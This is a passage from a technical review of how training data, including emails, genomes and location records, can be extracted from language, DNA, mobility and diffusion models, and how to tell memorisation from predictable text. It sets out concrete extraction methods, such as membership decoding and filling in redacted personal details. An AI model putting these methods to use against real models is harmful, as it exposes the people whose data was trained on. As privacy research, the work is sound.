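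In practice, the attacker must choose one threshold, and a strict one narrows the gap between S-ReCaLL and likelihood. Of the 1,000 chosen endings, about 508 are right and 492 wrong. At a threshold that accepts 5% of the wrong endings (about 25), S-ReCaLL keeps 40.9% of the right ones (about 208) and likelihood keeps 37.2% (about 189). Nearly nine in ten accepted endings are then correct with either score, but the attacker discards about 300 correct ones. A lenient threshold that keeps 95% of the right endings accepts 52.3% of the wrong ones with likelihood and 42.0% with S-ReCaLL.

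The attacker also has no list of right and wrong answers for setting the threshold. Without such a list, an outsider would find it hard to reproduce the best result on the benchmark passages, an area of 91.3% from a classifier that combined all the scores. Al Sahili and colleagues trained that classifier on endings they had already marked as right or wrong.

A classifier given only the words in each ending, without any output from the model, reached 64.2% on the 15,000 passages. Part of every score's apparent performance may therefore come from the kind of text, since some kinds are easier to extract than others. Scoring the prefix and suffix together, rather than the suffix alone, reduced the figure for likelihood from 82.6% to 70.0%, because the prefix is known to be training data and its score only adds noise. S-ReCaLL does not always beat likelihood, and in a test on phone numbers in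 two fine-tuned models, it did better on one and worse on the other.

To confirm an ending, Zhang and colleagues compare it with the others sampled for the same opening. They multiply its probability by the number of times it was sampled, then divide by the sum of that product over all the endings sampled for that opening. This gives a share between 0 and 1 that is comparable across openings. They sorted the answers by this share and counted how many were right before the hundredth mistake. On the original model, without the trained input vectors, the count was 380, compared with 322 when sorting by perplexity and 256 with the zlib score. The percentage of openings answered correctly was almost unchanged, at 50.9% against 51.3%. As in the study by Al Sahili and colleagues, the better score helped the attacker identify the right answers but did not produce more of them.

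### Membership scores during decoding

Ranking can find the right ending only if it is in the pool of candidates. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), Chen and Shokri proposed membership decoding, which uses membership information earlier, while the model is still generating text.

For an ending of ten tokens, Chen and Shokri first count the positions where the model's most probable next token, given the true text up to that point, is not the true one. Greedy decoding reproduces the ending if there are no such positions. An ending with one such position is a near miss, because greedy decoding fails even though the model would get the other nine tokens right given the true text.

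Membership decoding works one token at a time:

1. Take the 20 most probable next tokens, which is as many as some commercial services reveal.
2. Look up the probability of each token in the target model, *f*, and in a small reference model, *h*.
3. Compute the score below for each token, add the token with the highest score to the text, and go back to step 1.

$$\text{score}=\frac{4f}{3h+1}$$

Suppose the target model gives a generic word a probability of 0.5 and the true word 0.4, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.05. Greedy decoding chooses the generic word. Membership decoding chooses the true word, which scores 1.39 against 0.71 for the generic one. The 1 in the denominator keeps membership decoding from choosing very unlikely tokens. Under a plain ratio *f*/*h*, a token with a probability of 0.001 in the target model and 0.00001 in the reference model would score 100 and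 be chosen. When Chen and Shokri tried the plain ratio, it failed on nearly every ending, including those that greedy decoding gets right.

The tests of membership decoding used Pythia models of one to twelve billion parameters, with a 70-million-parameter Pythia model as the reference. The passages came from seven parts of the Pile, and the prefixes were over 100 tokens long. Averaged over the seven parts, the method recovered 4.9% to 9.1% of the endings with one near miss, depending on the model, and less than 1% of those with two. Greedy decoding recovers none of these by definition. But membership decoding also lost 12% to 16% of the endings that greedy decoding gets right, because its score sometimes ranked another candidate above a correct first choice.

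For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the method completes slightly fewer endings than greedy decoding, about 10.2% of the total compared with 10.5%. The 10.2% comes from weighting the method's results by how common each kind of ending is in each part of the Pile. An attacker could complete about 11.3% by running both methods, but would often get two different endings for the same opening and have to choose between them.

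Chen and Shokri describe the remaining 89.5% of the endings as partially memorised. This goes further than their evidence, because a good language model guesses many tokens correctly in text it has never seen, and they do not compare their counts with those for unseen passages. The same figures show how much the challenge's selection matters. With over 100 tokens of context and ten tokens to complete, greedy decoding succeeded on 44.2% of the code from GitHub but on 1.3% of the PubMed Central papers.

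### Membership inference and extraction risk

All of these methods use a membership score to help with extraction, which suggests that the texts easiest to identify as training data are also the easiest to extract. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using an attack far stronger than any real attacker could carry out. They trained more than 4,000 models, each on a random half of a collection of web text, so that some models had seen any given text and others had not. The attack, called LiRA, compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 such reference models and decides whether it is closer to those of the models that had seen the text or those that had not.

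For a 140-million-parameter model trained once on about seven million texts, Hayes and colleagues picked out the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. The most extractable of the 713 had a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need around 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. They found no link between how easily LiRA identified a text and how easily the model would reproduce it.

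This fits the distinction Liu and colleagues drew between a ratio, which LiRA measures, and an absolute probability, which extraction depends on. It also explains why plain likelihood does well on the benchmark, since it measures the absolute probability that determines whether the model produces an ending at all.

The experiment is limited because the model was small, it saw each text only once, and Hayes and colleagues checked extraction only for the texts with the highest LiRA scores. Their result shows that a text can be easy to identify as training data and still be practically impossible to extract, but not that extractable texts are hard to identify. On the challenge's passages, which the model had memorised well, even plain likelihood separated right endings from wrong ones fairly well.

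## DNA, location records and other kinds of sequence

Ranking by perplexity favors any sequence that is easy to predict, whether or not the model memorized it. With GPT-2, the false positives included repeated phrases. Repetitive stretches occur throughout genomes, and in DNA the raw ranking can place memorized sequences below unmemorized ones.

### Canaries in DNA

DNA has only four bases, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4, or 2 bits per base. Trained models often do little better on DNA they have not seen. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted random 64-base canaries in small collections of DNA and fine-tuned four models on them, including Evo, the seven-billion-parameter predecessor of Evo 2. After fine-tuning on a collection of E. coli DNA, Evo had a perplexity of 2.53 on the canaries and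 3.86 on unseen DNA. Low perplexity was a sound sign of memorisation in this test because a model can predict random bases only if it has seen them.

Nemecek and colleagues then gave each model the opening of a canary and used a beam search to look for the rest. They report recovering every canary from Evo on three collections of real DNA, including those inserted once. A transformer with 13 million parameters yielded 8% to 12% of the canaries inserted once and 88% to 100% of those inserted 20 times.

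An attacker would probably extract less than this test did. The canaries appeared a total of 900 times in a training set with only 1,000 real sequences. The test also ranked the true canary among the search's results, which an attacker could not do. On E. coli, the small transformer had an average perplexity of 3.91 for canaries and 3.94 for unseen DNA, hardly better than guessing. At that perplexity, a search on its own would probably not have found nearly all of the most repeated canaries.

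### Why the lowest perplexity picked repetitive DNA

Mao and colleagues tried to recover natural sequences, rather than planted ones, from the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, whose public training collection holds more than 8.8 trillion bases. They used the collection's records of bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and plasmids (small DNA molecules that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosomes). They split these records in two, took prefixes from one half and searched the other half for copies of the model's output.

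In a side experiment, the researchers tested whether perplexity could identify continuations copied from the training data. In each of 27 runs, they used greedy decoding to generate one 5,000-base continuation for each of 300 prefixes. Of the 8,049 valid continuations, 147 matched a training record over at least 500 bases. They then picked the continuation with the lowest perplexity from each run. None of these 27 picks contained a match, and 26 failed at least one test for repetitive sequence.

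Finding no matches among 27 picks is weak evidence by itself, since 27 random picks would have contained half a match on average. The median perplexities, 1.079 for the continuations with a match and 1.008 for the rest, are better evidence.

Mao and colleagues also scored a larger set of 11,100 outcomes, 39 of which were real recoveries that had passed their filters. Ranking the outcomes from highest perplexity to lowest gave an area under the curve of 0.833, where 0.5 would be chance. But recoveries were so rare that the ranking helped little in practice. The best cut-off, a perplexity of at least 1.19, selected 841 outcomes, of which 16 were recoveries. That is a precision of 1.9%, compared with a base rate of 0.35%, and the cut-off missed the other 23 recoveries. This result is optimistic because they chose the cut-off on the same data. Part of the 0.833 also comes from the definition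 of a recovery, since the filters had already removed repetitive sequences from the positive cases.

The direction reverses because all of these continuations were very easy for the model to predict, and the repetitive ones were the easiest. Over 5,000 bases, a perplexity of 1.079 means about 550 bits of surprise and one of 1.008 means about 57, while random guessing would mean 10,000. Recovered sequences have low perplexity, consistent with the original idea behind the attack. Loops have even lower perplexity because after a few rounds the model can predict each new copy from the one before it. Greedy decoding makes this worse because it has no randomness to break the loop. Wuhrmann and colleagues also found surprisingly low perplexity in looping text.

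Experiments on protein models support this explanation. In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) appended a copy of a protein sequence to itself and scored the result. In ESM2, a transformer that predicts hidden positions from the context on both sides, perplexity fell to about 1, the lowest possible value, even when the sequence was random. When they also hid the corresponding position in the other copy, the uncertainty returned, which shows that the model had been copying from that position. In ProGen2, which reads from left to right, perplexity fell sharply but not all the way, because the model has no earlier copy to use when predicting the first one.

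The size of the effect depends on the model's design. A convolutional model became completely certain only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids, and a model of a third design never became completely certain. Kantroo and colleagues did not test Evo 2, so look-up is a likely but undemonstrated cause of Evo 2's low scores on repetitive DNA.

### Keeping the continuations that agree

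The main attack on Evo 2 looks for agreement among up to 30 continuations of each prefix, without using probabilities. Mao and colleagues sampled the continuations at a temperature of 0.35, which makes likely sequences recur. Exact matching would be too strict for DNA, where one inserted or missing base shifts everything after it, so they aligned the continuations in pairs. They computed each pair's identity as the number of matching bases divided by the total number of matching, substituted, inserted and deleted bases. A group of continuations counted as agreeing if it had at least eight members and every pair in it reached 99% identity over a single stretch covering at least 70% of both sequences.

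They made 304 runs with 300 prefixes each, half using 300-base prefixes and half using 500-base prefixes, aiming for about 2.7 million continuations. Of the 888 resulting groups, 85 (9.6%) had at least one member that matched a training record over at least 500 bases. The longest match covered the full 5,000 bases.

Agreement has the same weakness as perplexity, because a model that gets stuck repeating a sequence will often repeat the same one again. Stricter filters removed continuations that were too repetitive or matched more than one record in the searched data. This left 22 groups, 15 of which had matches of at least 1,000 bases. Several groups contained the same stretch, so the 22 came from 14 places in the training data.

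Requiring larger groups gives a purer list but loses most of the finds:

| Minimum group size | Groups | With a match of 500 bases or more | Left after strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14,535 | 380 (2.6%) | 71 (0.5%) |
| 8 | 888 | 85 (9.6%) | 22 (2.5%) |
| 25 | 144 | 23 (16.0%) | 7 (4.9%) |
| 30 | 86 | 14 (16.3%) | 3 (3.5%) |

Longer prefixes mainly produced more short matches. The 500-base prefixes produced 60 groups with a match and the 300-base prefixes produced 25, but they produced 23 and 22 matches over 1,000 bases, respectively. Stopping the model whenever it began to loop and sampling again made each continuation take about 40% longer without raising the success rate. In a smaller test on messenger RNA, the working copies that cells make of their genes, four of 115 groups had a match, and one match, 531 bases long, passed the strict filters.

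### Recovered sequence or shared ancestry

Related organisms inherit long stretches of nearly identical DNA. When Evo 2 continues a prefix from one phage, it may generate the rest of that phage's genome, and the search may then match it to a close relative among the other records. The attacker would gain nothing from this match, because the collection that supplied the prefix already contained the sequence.

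Mao and colleagues compared each recovered stretch with the attacker's own half of the records and discarded it if that half contained a near-identical counterpart. When a counterpart had to be at least 99% identical, 11 of the 22 recoveries remained. When the threshold was 98%, four remained. Three of these are overlapping stretches of about 3,500 bases from one phage, and the fourth is a 517-base piece of a plasmid. By the strictest count, the attack therefore recovered sequences from two places in the training data, using millions of continuations.

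This control establishes that the attacker did not already have the sequence, but not fully that Evo 2 had memorised it. A model that has learned a family of phages well might generate something very close to a member it has never seen. Comparing the output with phages sequenced after the training data ended would help to distinguish memorisation from generalisation, and Cooper and colleagues made a similar comparison using later Wikipedia passages. The match counts cover only the phage and plasmid records that Mao and colleagues searched, so a sequence that looks unique may have copies elsewhere in the 8.8 trillion bases.

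The recovered sequences came from public records and exposed nobody. The concern is models fine-tuned on patients' DNA. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a person cannot replace a leaked genome, that a few hundred genetic variants are enough to identify someone, and that a leak also exposes the person's relatives.

### Models that predict people's movements

Navigation services and city planners use models that predict where a person will go next. The tokens are places, such as phone masts or squares on a map, and a sequence is one person's movements over several days. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) audited seven such models and found that the usual exposure test is poorly suited to them.

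Ranking candidates on likelihood works as a test of memorisation for random digits because every value is equally plausible. It works less well for location records, because a sequence of random places is an implausible journey, and a model will rank almost any real journey above it without having memorised that journey. There is also no clear line between what the model should learn and what it should not store. For example, a person's daily route to work is private, but the model needs it to make good predictions.

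Kouam and colleagues therefore compared people who moved in similar ways. They cut the records into three-day sequences with one location per half hour, then grouped the sequences by pattern of movement, ignoring where it took place. They put one sequence from each of 2,000 groups in the training data and kept the others, at least 100 per group, as matched controls. After training, they ranked each training sequence among its controls by likelihood and computed exposure from the rank.

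With a simple recurrent model, the median exposure was 4.19 on phone records from Shenzhen, 1.79 on phone records from Shanghai and 5.64 on location traces from a Japanese urban area. Jagielski calculates that random ranks would give a median of 1. The signal is strong in Shenzhen and Japan but weak in Shanghai. Training sequences ranked in the top tenth of their group 67% of the time in Shenzhen, 89% in Japan and 22% in Shanghai, compared with 10% by chance.

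Exposure also varied between models, and not in step with how well they predicted. These are the results for Shenzhen:

| Model | Next place predicted correctly | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-Flashback, a very small network | 32.0% | 5.07 |
| Recurrent network, 72 hours of history | 90.0% | 4.57 |
| Recurrent network, 24 hours of history | 89.7% | 4.31 |
| DeepMove, with history averaged | 92.4% | 3.02 |
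| Markov chain using the last two places | 91.3% | 2.82 |
| DeepMove, with attention to past days | 92.7% | 2.49 |
| LSTPM, a recurrent model with long- and short-term parts | 86.5% | 2.31 |

The best predictor had one of the lowest exposures, and the worst had the highest. Some of the exposure may reflect which places appeared in the training data more than memorization of a person's movements. The models were trained on only 2,000 sequences, while the Japanese data contain more than 30,000 places, so a control sequence could easily include places absent from training and rank low for that reason alone. Kouam and colleagues leave separating a place's general popularity from one person's habits to later work.

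They also ran the original canary test, planting one sequence of random places and ranking it among 10,000 others. The result did not track the exposure of real people. The canary scored near the bottom of the range for real sequences in LSTPM, but well above the typical real sequence in the 24-hour recurrent network and the attention version of DeepMove. The researchers conclude that the canary measures something different from what happens to real users. A single canary per model is a noisy measurement, so the mismatch may partly be chance.

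The models memorised people who often return to the same few places far more than people who explore new ones. This agrees with the effect of repetition, since home and workplace fill most of the sequence for someone with a regular life. It differs from the usual worry about text, which is that rare strings are at risk.

Kouam and colleagues tested whether memorisation helps an attacker by supplying the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a sequence and searching for the rest. In the Shanghai data, more strongly memorised sequences took fewer attempts to recover. They also supplied a person's home and tried to infer the workplace, and again found a clear link with memorisation in Shanghai. Both links were weaker in the other two collections, where the workplace link nearly vanished.

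### Diffusion models and gaps in the middle

Most of the attacks above give a model a prefix and have it generate the continuation. A diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a sequence, over several steps and in any order, so an attack that supplies only a prefix tests just one of the ways such a model can reveal its training data.

The score changes too, because the probability of a text now depends on the order in which the model fills it in. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, multiply the probability of each correct token given the tokens visible at that step. If the model fills in the set of positions Δ*ₖ* at step *k*, out of *N* steps, the probability for one order is

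$$\prod_{k=1}^{N}\;\prod_{i\in\Delta_k}\Pr(x_i\mid \text{tokens visible before step }k)$$

They then average this over many random orders. The number of steps used to fill a gap also affects the probability of extraction. Suppose a gap of two tokens has two equally likely fillings, and once the first token is filled, the model predicts the matching second token with probability 0.99. Filling both positions at once gives the right pair with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, while filling them one after the other gives 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50. In a test on 3,000 email addresses from the Enron messages, LLaDA-8B had at least an even chance of producing the address within 10,000 attempts for 9 of them when it filled the gap in one step, and for 179 when it filled one token at a time.

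Luo and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data. When the prompt was only the preceding text, the same test found 16 addresses for the diffusion model and 213 for the left-to-right model. Taken alone, this result suggests that diffusion models are much safer.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) shows how much that conclusion depends on the prompt. When given 50 of a passage's 100 tokens, LLaDA-8B reproduced the other 50 exactly for 0.18% of training passages if the given tokens were the opening, and for 0.41% if they were split between the two ends. For email addresses, the rates were 2.0% with openings and 6.3% with the two ends. For passages outside the training data, the rate was about 0.1% in both cases.

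An attacker can recover even more with a copy in which only the personal details are blacked out, such as one a court might have ordered released. Across two models and two kinds of personal data, filling in the blanks recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much as prompting with the text before the blank. Part of the gain comes from having more text, but the comparison at 50 tokens isolates the effect of position.

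Left-to-right models can also use the words after a gap, though indirectly. The attacker samples 16 candidates from the opening, appends the known ending to each, and keeps the version with the lowest perplexity. The table gives the share of Enron addresses recovered exactly:

| Model | Text before the gap, greedy decoding | 16 candidates ranked with the text after | Gap filled from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
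| LLaMA-2-7B (left to right) | 35.9% | 49.9% | not available |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 16.3% | 23.4% | 40.5% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 2.9% | 4.7% | 10.8% |

Infilling narrows the difference, but the ordinary model still leaks the most once the attacker ranks candidates. All three models had made five passes over 10,000 Enron messages, far more repetition than pretraining usually involves. The pretraining data of the two diffusion models are not public, so these rates are weak evidence of what the released versions have memorised.

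Because the diffusion models can fill gaps, they can also generate a prompt from its answer. After fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and answers, they reproduced 2% to 3% of the training prompts exactly when given only the answer. Someone with a published answer might therefore be able to recover the private prompt behind it.

### Code that behaves like the original

A model can reveal code from its training data without copying the text. A company's pricing rule is still the same rule after its variables are renamed and its steps reordered, but a search for matching text will miss it. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) therefore compared what the code did when run. They gave a model the first line of a function from its training data, along with the preceding code, and had the model write the rest. A software agent then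 ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the results.

A function counted as functionally memorised if the two versions behaved the same on at least 80% of inputs, their text overlapped little, and a reference model without that training did not reproduce the behaviour. Across four open models, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions tested met this definition, all chosen because they contained logic worth protecting. Near-verbatim copying, measured against the same reference models, affected 0.3% to 1.0%. In OLMo 3 32B, a text comparison missed 92% of all the functions flagged by running the code.

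In one example, a function contained hard-coded values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a quite different version that gave the same result on 80% of inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none. Such a leak can occur even if the original text does not have a low log-perplexity, so ranking exact copies by likelihood can miss it.

The reference models were earlier checkpoints or base versions of the same models. The later versions had trained on a lot of code besides the functions under test, so some of the matches may come from a general improvement at writing code. The leaked functions also tended to have many differently written equivalents in the training data, with an average of 83 for Python, compared with 14 for functions that did not leak.

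## Telling memorised text from predictable text

Finding a model's output in its training data doesn't show why the model produced it. The model may have memorised the passage, the passage may be so conventional that any good model would continue it the same way, or the prompt may have contained it. The confirmation scores used in targeted extraction help an attacker pick out correct endings, but a correct ending can still be a good guess.

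### When the prompt gives the answer away

Carlini and colleagues used only short prompts so that GPT-2 could not simply copy its output from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues measured this kind of copying by asking the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B to repeat 50-token passages word for word. Half of the 6,000 passages came from Wikipedia entries in the training data and half from entries written after the training cutoff. The model reproduced 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the others, a difference well within sampling error. Testing only the training passages would have given an apparent extraction rate of 70%, all of it due to copying from the prompt.

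In 2024, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues proposed treating a text as memorised if a computer search can find a prompt that is shorter than the text and makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues ran this search on Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model, and found a 14-token prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. Passing this test therefore does not establish that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

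The Brunson example is weaker than it looks. Cooper and colleagues had to relax the criterion for success, because 11 of their 16 runs of the original program accepted prompts that did not produce the target. The Brunson prompt also contains several words of the remark. With the original criterion, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues never succeeded on random strings or on news sentences published after the training data ended.

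### A threshold set by known non-members

Cooper and colleagues propose a matched comparison. The tester takes a candidate that may be training data and collects controls, which are texts of the same source, format and length that the model cannot have trained on. The tester then scores the candidate and the controls the same way, with the same kind of prompt and decoding method. The score is normally the generation probability, the chance that the model outputs the text in full in one attempt. The tester claims memorisation only if the candidate scores higher than all but a few of the controls.

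To decide how many is "a few", Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical method that relies only on ranks. With *N* controls, the conformal p-value of a candidate *s* is

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

The tester chooses a tolerable false-positive rate α in advance and claims memorisation if the p-value is at most α. This happens exactly when the candidate scores strictly above the *K*-th highest control, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down.

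With 99 controls and a target of 5%, *K* is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If a candidate scores above the threshold, at most four controls score as high or higher, so its p-value is at most 5/100. If it only ties with the threshold, at least five controls score as high or higher, so its p-value is at least 6/100 and the tester makes no claim.

Suppose the candidate was never in the training data and the tester chose it in the same way as the 99 controls. Its score is then one of 100 interchangeable scores, so its chance of landing in the top five is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. Even a candidate that beats all 99 controls has a p-value of 1/100, so a tester who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

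A canary's rank divided by the number of possible values is its p-value, so its exposure is minus log₂ of that p-value, and a p-value of 5% corresponds to an exposure of about 4.3 bits. Because the canary is chosen at random, the values that were not chosen are perfect controls, whereas a tester working with natural text has to find controls.

The test does not need a special rule to exclude prompts that contain the answer. In the "repeat after me" experiment, the controls score as high as the training passages, so the threshold rises until almost nothing exceeds it. The same happens with looping text, such as "I love you" repeated, if the controls also loop.

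### The Wikipedia experiment

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to Wikipedia passages, which they had the original OLMo 2 32B complete. The 5,000 training passages came from entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data end, and the 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 tokens exactly, and whether it produced the next 50 exactly.

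At 10 tokens, the model reproduced 377 of the training passages (7.54%). It also reproduced 91 controls, which puts the test's false-positive rate at 92/5,001, or 1.84%. This is the baseline rate from predictability alone, and it is about 24% of the rate for training passages. A ten-token match is therefore weak evidence of memorisation in any single case, and the comparison does not identify which of the 377 passages the model had memorised. Chen and Shokri also used ten-token endings in their tests of membership decoding, and without a similar baseline it is impossible to tell how much of their success was due to memorisation.

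At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, but the rate for control passages fell to 0.04%. That rate came from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the training data ended. A 50-token match is therefore rarer than a shorter one but much better evidence of memorisation.

With greedy decoding, each passage is either a success or a failure, so Cooper and colleagues also computed the exact probability of generating each ending when sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. They set a probability threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and subtracted that rate from the share of training passages above the threshold. They call the result the calibrated memorisation rate.

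| Ending | Reproduced by greedy decoding | False-positive floor | Probability needed for a claim (0.1% target) | Calibrated memorisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

Greedy decoding reproduces ten times as many short endings as long ones, but the calibrated test finds more memorisation in the long ones. The model is almost certain to produce the short endings of several controls, so a training passage's short ending must be nearly certain too before the test counts it as memorised. Hardly any control has a 50-token ending with a noticeable probability, so a probability of about 1 in 110,000 is already suspicious for a training passage.

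The thresholds depend on a handful of top-scoring controls, so the test is sensitive to mistakes in choosing them. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cut-off, because new Wikipedia entries reuse old material. Ten of the 12 were among the highest scorers. Removing all 12 raised the calibrated rate for 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, where the top control alone sets the threshold. Contamination therefore makes the test too conservative, but removing a genuine non-member by mistake lowers the threshold and allows false claims.

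### Text that models complete without having trained on it

Other researchers doubt that extraction is strong evidence of memorisation. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For every document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

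In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the sequences, although none had appeared word for word in its training data.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) make the more general objection that a language model can output almost any string with the right prompt, and that a model that can add will give the sum of two numbers without having seen that sum before. They therefore measure memorisation in bits. If a text takes 200 bits to encode under a reference model that stands for general knowledge of language, and 150 bits under the model being tested, the tested model holds 50 bits of information about that particular text. Morris and colleagues thus correct for predictability using another model, rather than other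 texts as Cooper and colleagues do.

Morris and colleagues also measured extraction directly. They cut web text into 64-token sequences, removed exact duplicates, and trained models of various sizes on different amounts of this text. They then gave the models the first half of each sequence and asked for the second. Models trained on very small collections completed every training sequence. As the collections grew, the share completed fell until it almost exactly equalled the share for 10,000 sequences from outside the training data. Morris and colleagues conclude that, with enough deduplicated data, generalisation accounts for all the successful extraction.

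### How far near-duplicates explain the result

Cooper and colleagues reply that both teams counted texts as non-members when near-duplicates of them were still in the training data. A web page that differs from a training page only by a date or a name is technically new, but if the model completes it, the model is probably drawing on the training page.

Liu and colleagues' evidence supports this reply for the 40% figure. They searched the training data for close variants of a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found some for each. Many of the surviving sequences are boilerplate, such as plant data sheets and genealogy pages that repeat one template for thousands of surnames. Liu and colleagues say they found no case of creative generalisation.

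In their strictest version, though, they deleted every stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, which removes most near-copies. A model trained on the remaining text completed only about 1% of the targets, largely patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, which need no memorisation. Part of the drop from 40% may be due to the smaller training set, because the filter removed 31% of the data. But a ten-token filter removed less than 2% of the data and still lowered the completion rate, though by less. Bordt and Pawelczyk removed only exact copies, so their 74.4% does not bear on the reply.

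The reply is harder to assess for Morris and colleagues, because their test sequences came from the same web collection as the training data, and removing exact duplicates leaves near-copies in place. The two completion rates would be equal if all of the completed text was simply predictable, but also if the models had memorised templates that occur in both the training and test sequences. Telling these cases apart would require searching the training data for near-copies of the test sequences that the models completed. Cooper and colleagues did check their own controls this way, and the one 50-token control that OLMo 2 reproduced was contaminated.

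Morris and colleagues' experiment is a matched comparison, since it sets the rate for training text against the rate for comparable unseen text. The two teams therefore agree more on method than their conclusions suggest, and differences in their data may explain their different findings. Morris and colleagues removed repeated sequences from their collections, whereas Wikipedia passages from 2021 to 2023 had time to be copied to other websites before OLMo 2's training data ended. A model can memorise a repeated passage even when it retains little from the average text.

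Cooper and colleagues also overstate how far Liu and colleagues go. Liu and colleagues reserve the word "extraction" for completions of text that someone has shown to be in the training data, and they mainly criticise defining membership by shared runs of tokens. To show how badly that definition can fail, they took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each and fine-tuned models on the copies. In one version, each token had a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one. Even a model with half a billion parameters then completed the original text word for word, although no long run of it had appeared in training.

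Cooper and colleagues use a broader definition that counts a text as a member if the training data contain a version within a chosen number of edits. In their work on books, they allow five changed tokens in 50. A text that is half random tokens falls far outside that limit, so this definition would also call the original a non-member. The case is artificial, and Liu and colleagues report that they could not produce the effect with natural data, but it shows that an edit limit can miss information that reached the model in another form.

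Extracting a long, distinctive passage of natural text is evidence that the content was in the training data, as long as controls almost never reach the same score. It does not show which copy the model learned from. A publisher who recovers an article from a model has good evidence that the model trained on the text, but the developer may have collected it from a site that reposted it.

### Mismatched texts in membership tests

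Research on membership inference shows that a matched comparison can be badly misleading if its controls differ from the training texts in ways other than membership. Suppose a benchmark takes its training texts from before 2023 and its unseen texts from later. The model assigns lower likelihood to the later texts because they mention people and events absent from its training data. A score based on likelihood will separate the two groups well, but so would a program that only looks for dates and doesn't use the model.

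Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, warn builders of benchmarks against introducing such differences by accident. They suggest that attacks on large models do poorly because models trained in one pass over a huge collection may keep little trace of any one text, and because texts inside and outside the collection may overlap too much to separate clearly. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, say that when attacks on language models appear to succeed, the usual reason is a badly designed experiment with shortcuts of this kind. Liu and colleagues also cite Meeus and colleagues' *Inherent Challenges of Post-Hoc Membership Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) on flawed evaluations, and a 2024 study by Das, Zhang and Tramèr that found differences between the two groups of texts in existing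 test collections.

Experiments that assign texts to training at random, like the coin-toss test by Banaei and colleagues, remove the shortcut, and attacks have only modest success in them. Even the strong attack by Hayes and colleagues had an area under the ROC curve below 0.7 in practical settings. Puerto and colleagues argue that membership inference can still work when the tester has many documents from the same source, because a signal too faint to detect in one text can add up over a collection.

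The Wikipedia experiment also separates its two groups by date, so the same doubt applies to it. If passages from 2024 are harder for OLMo 2 to predict for reasons other than membership, the controls score too low and the threshold lets through some passages that the model has not memorised. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching is a best effort and that a poor match can push the false-positive rate above the stated one. For long endings, only a large error would overturn the result, because better-matched controls would have to raise the floor to about 18 times its current level to account for the 0.74%. At ten tokens, a floor four times as high would be enough.

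### What the test leaves open

Sometimes no good controls exist. Cooper and colleagues point out that Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of every large model, and there will be no new stories by him to use as controls. A tester could use other mystery stories from outside the training data, but any claim of memorisation would then be relative to mystery fiction in general, not to Conan Doyle's style. For a whole book by a living author, Cooper and colleagues take the controls from a later book by the same author.

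The false-positive rate also applies to one candidate at a time. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 texts at a 5% threshold, and the model has memorised 100 of them and trained on none of the others. Even if the test catches all 100, the auditor should expect about 495 false claims, so about five in six claims would be wrong. A strict correction divides the target rate by the number of texts, but this requires many controls. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 controls, an auditor can hold the chance of any false claim to 5% over at most 250 texts.

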